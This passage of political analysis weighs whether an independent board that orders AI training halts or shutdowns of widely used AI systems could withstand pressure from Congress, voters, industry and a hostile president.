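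Opponents can reply that the board protects legislators least when its decisions are most unpopular. An order that stops one company from training a new model takes little from most voters and may well be popular, and the company is easy to blame. But if the board shuts down systems that people use every day, voters in nearly every district lose something, the industry has a reason to unite, and members have to explain why they created the board and why they have not overruled it. A hostile president could then help the shutdown's opponents end it within days.

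The opponents seem to have the better argument at both extremes. Their advantage is less clear for an order against a single company whose system runs in thousands of hospitals and offices. The losses would be painful but uneven, and many members would still have little to fear from their own voters. In that case, a respected board might make members who privately support the order willing to leave it alone. That would depend heavily on the president. If he sided with members from angry districts, even a modest number of them could overturn the order, provided enough other members believed the danger was a hoax.
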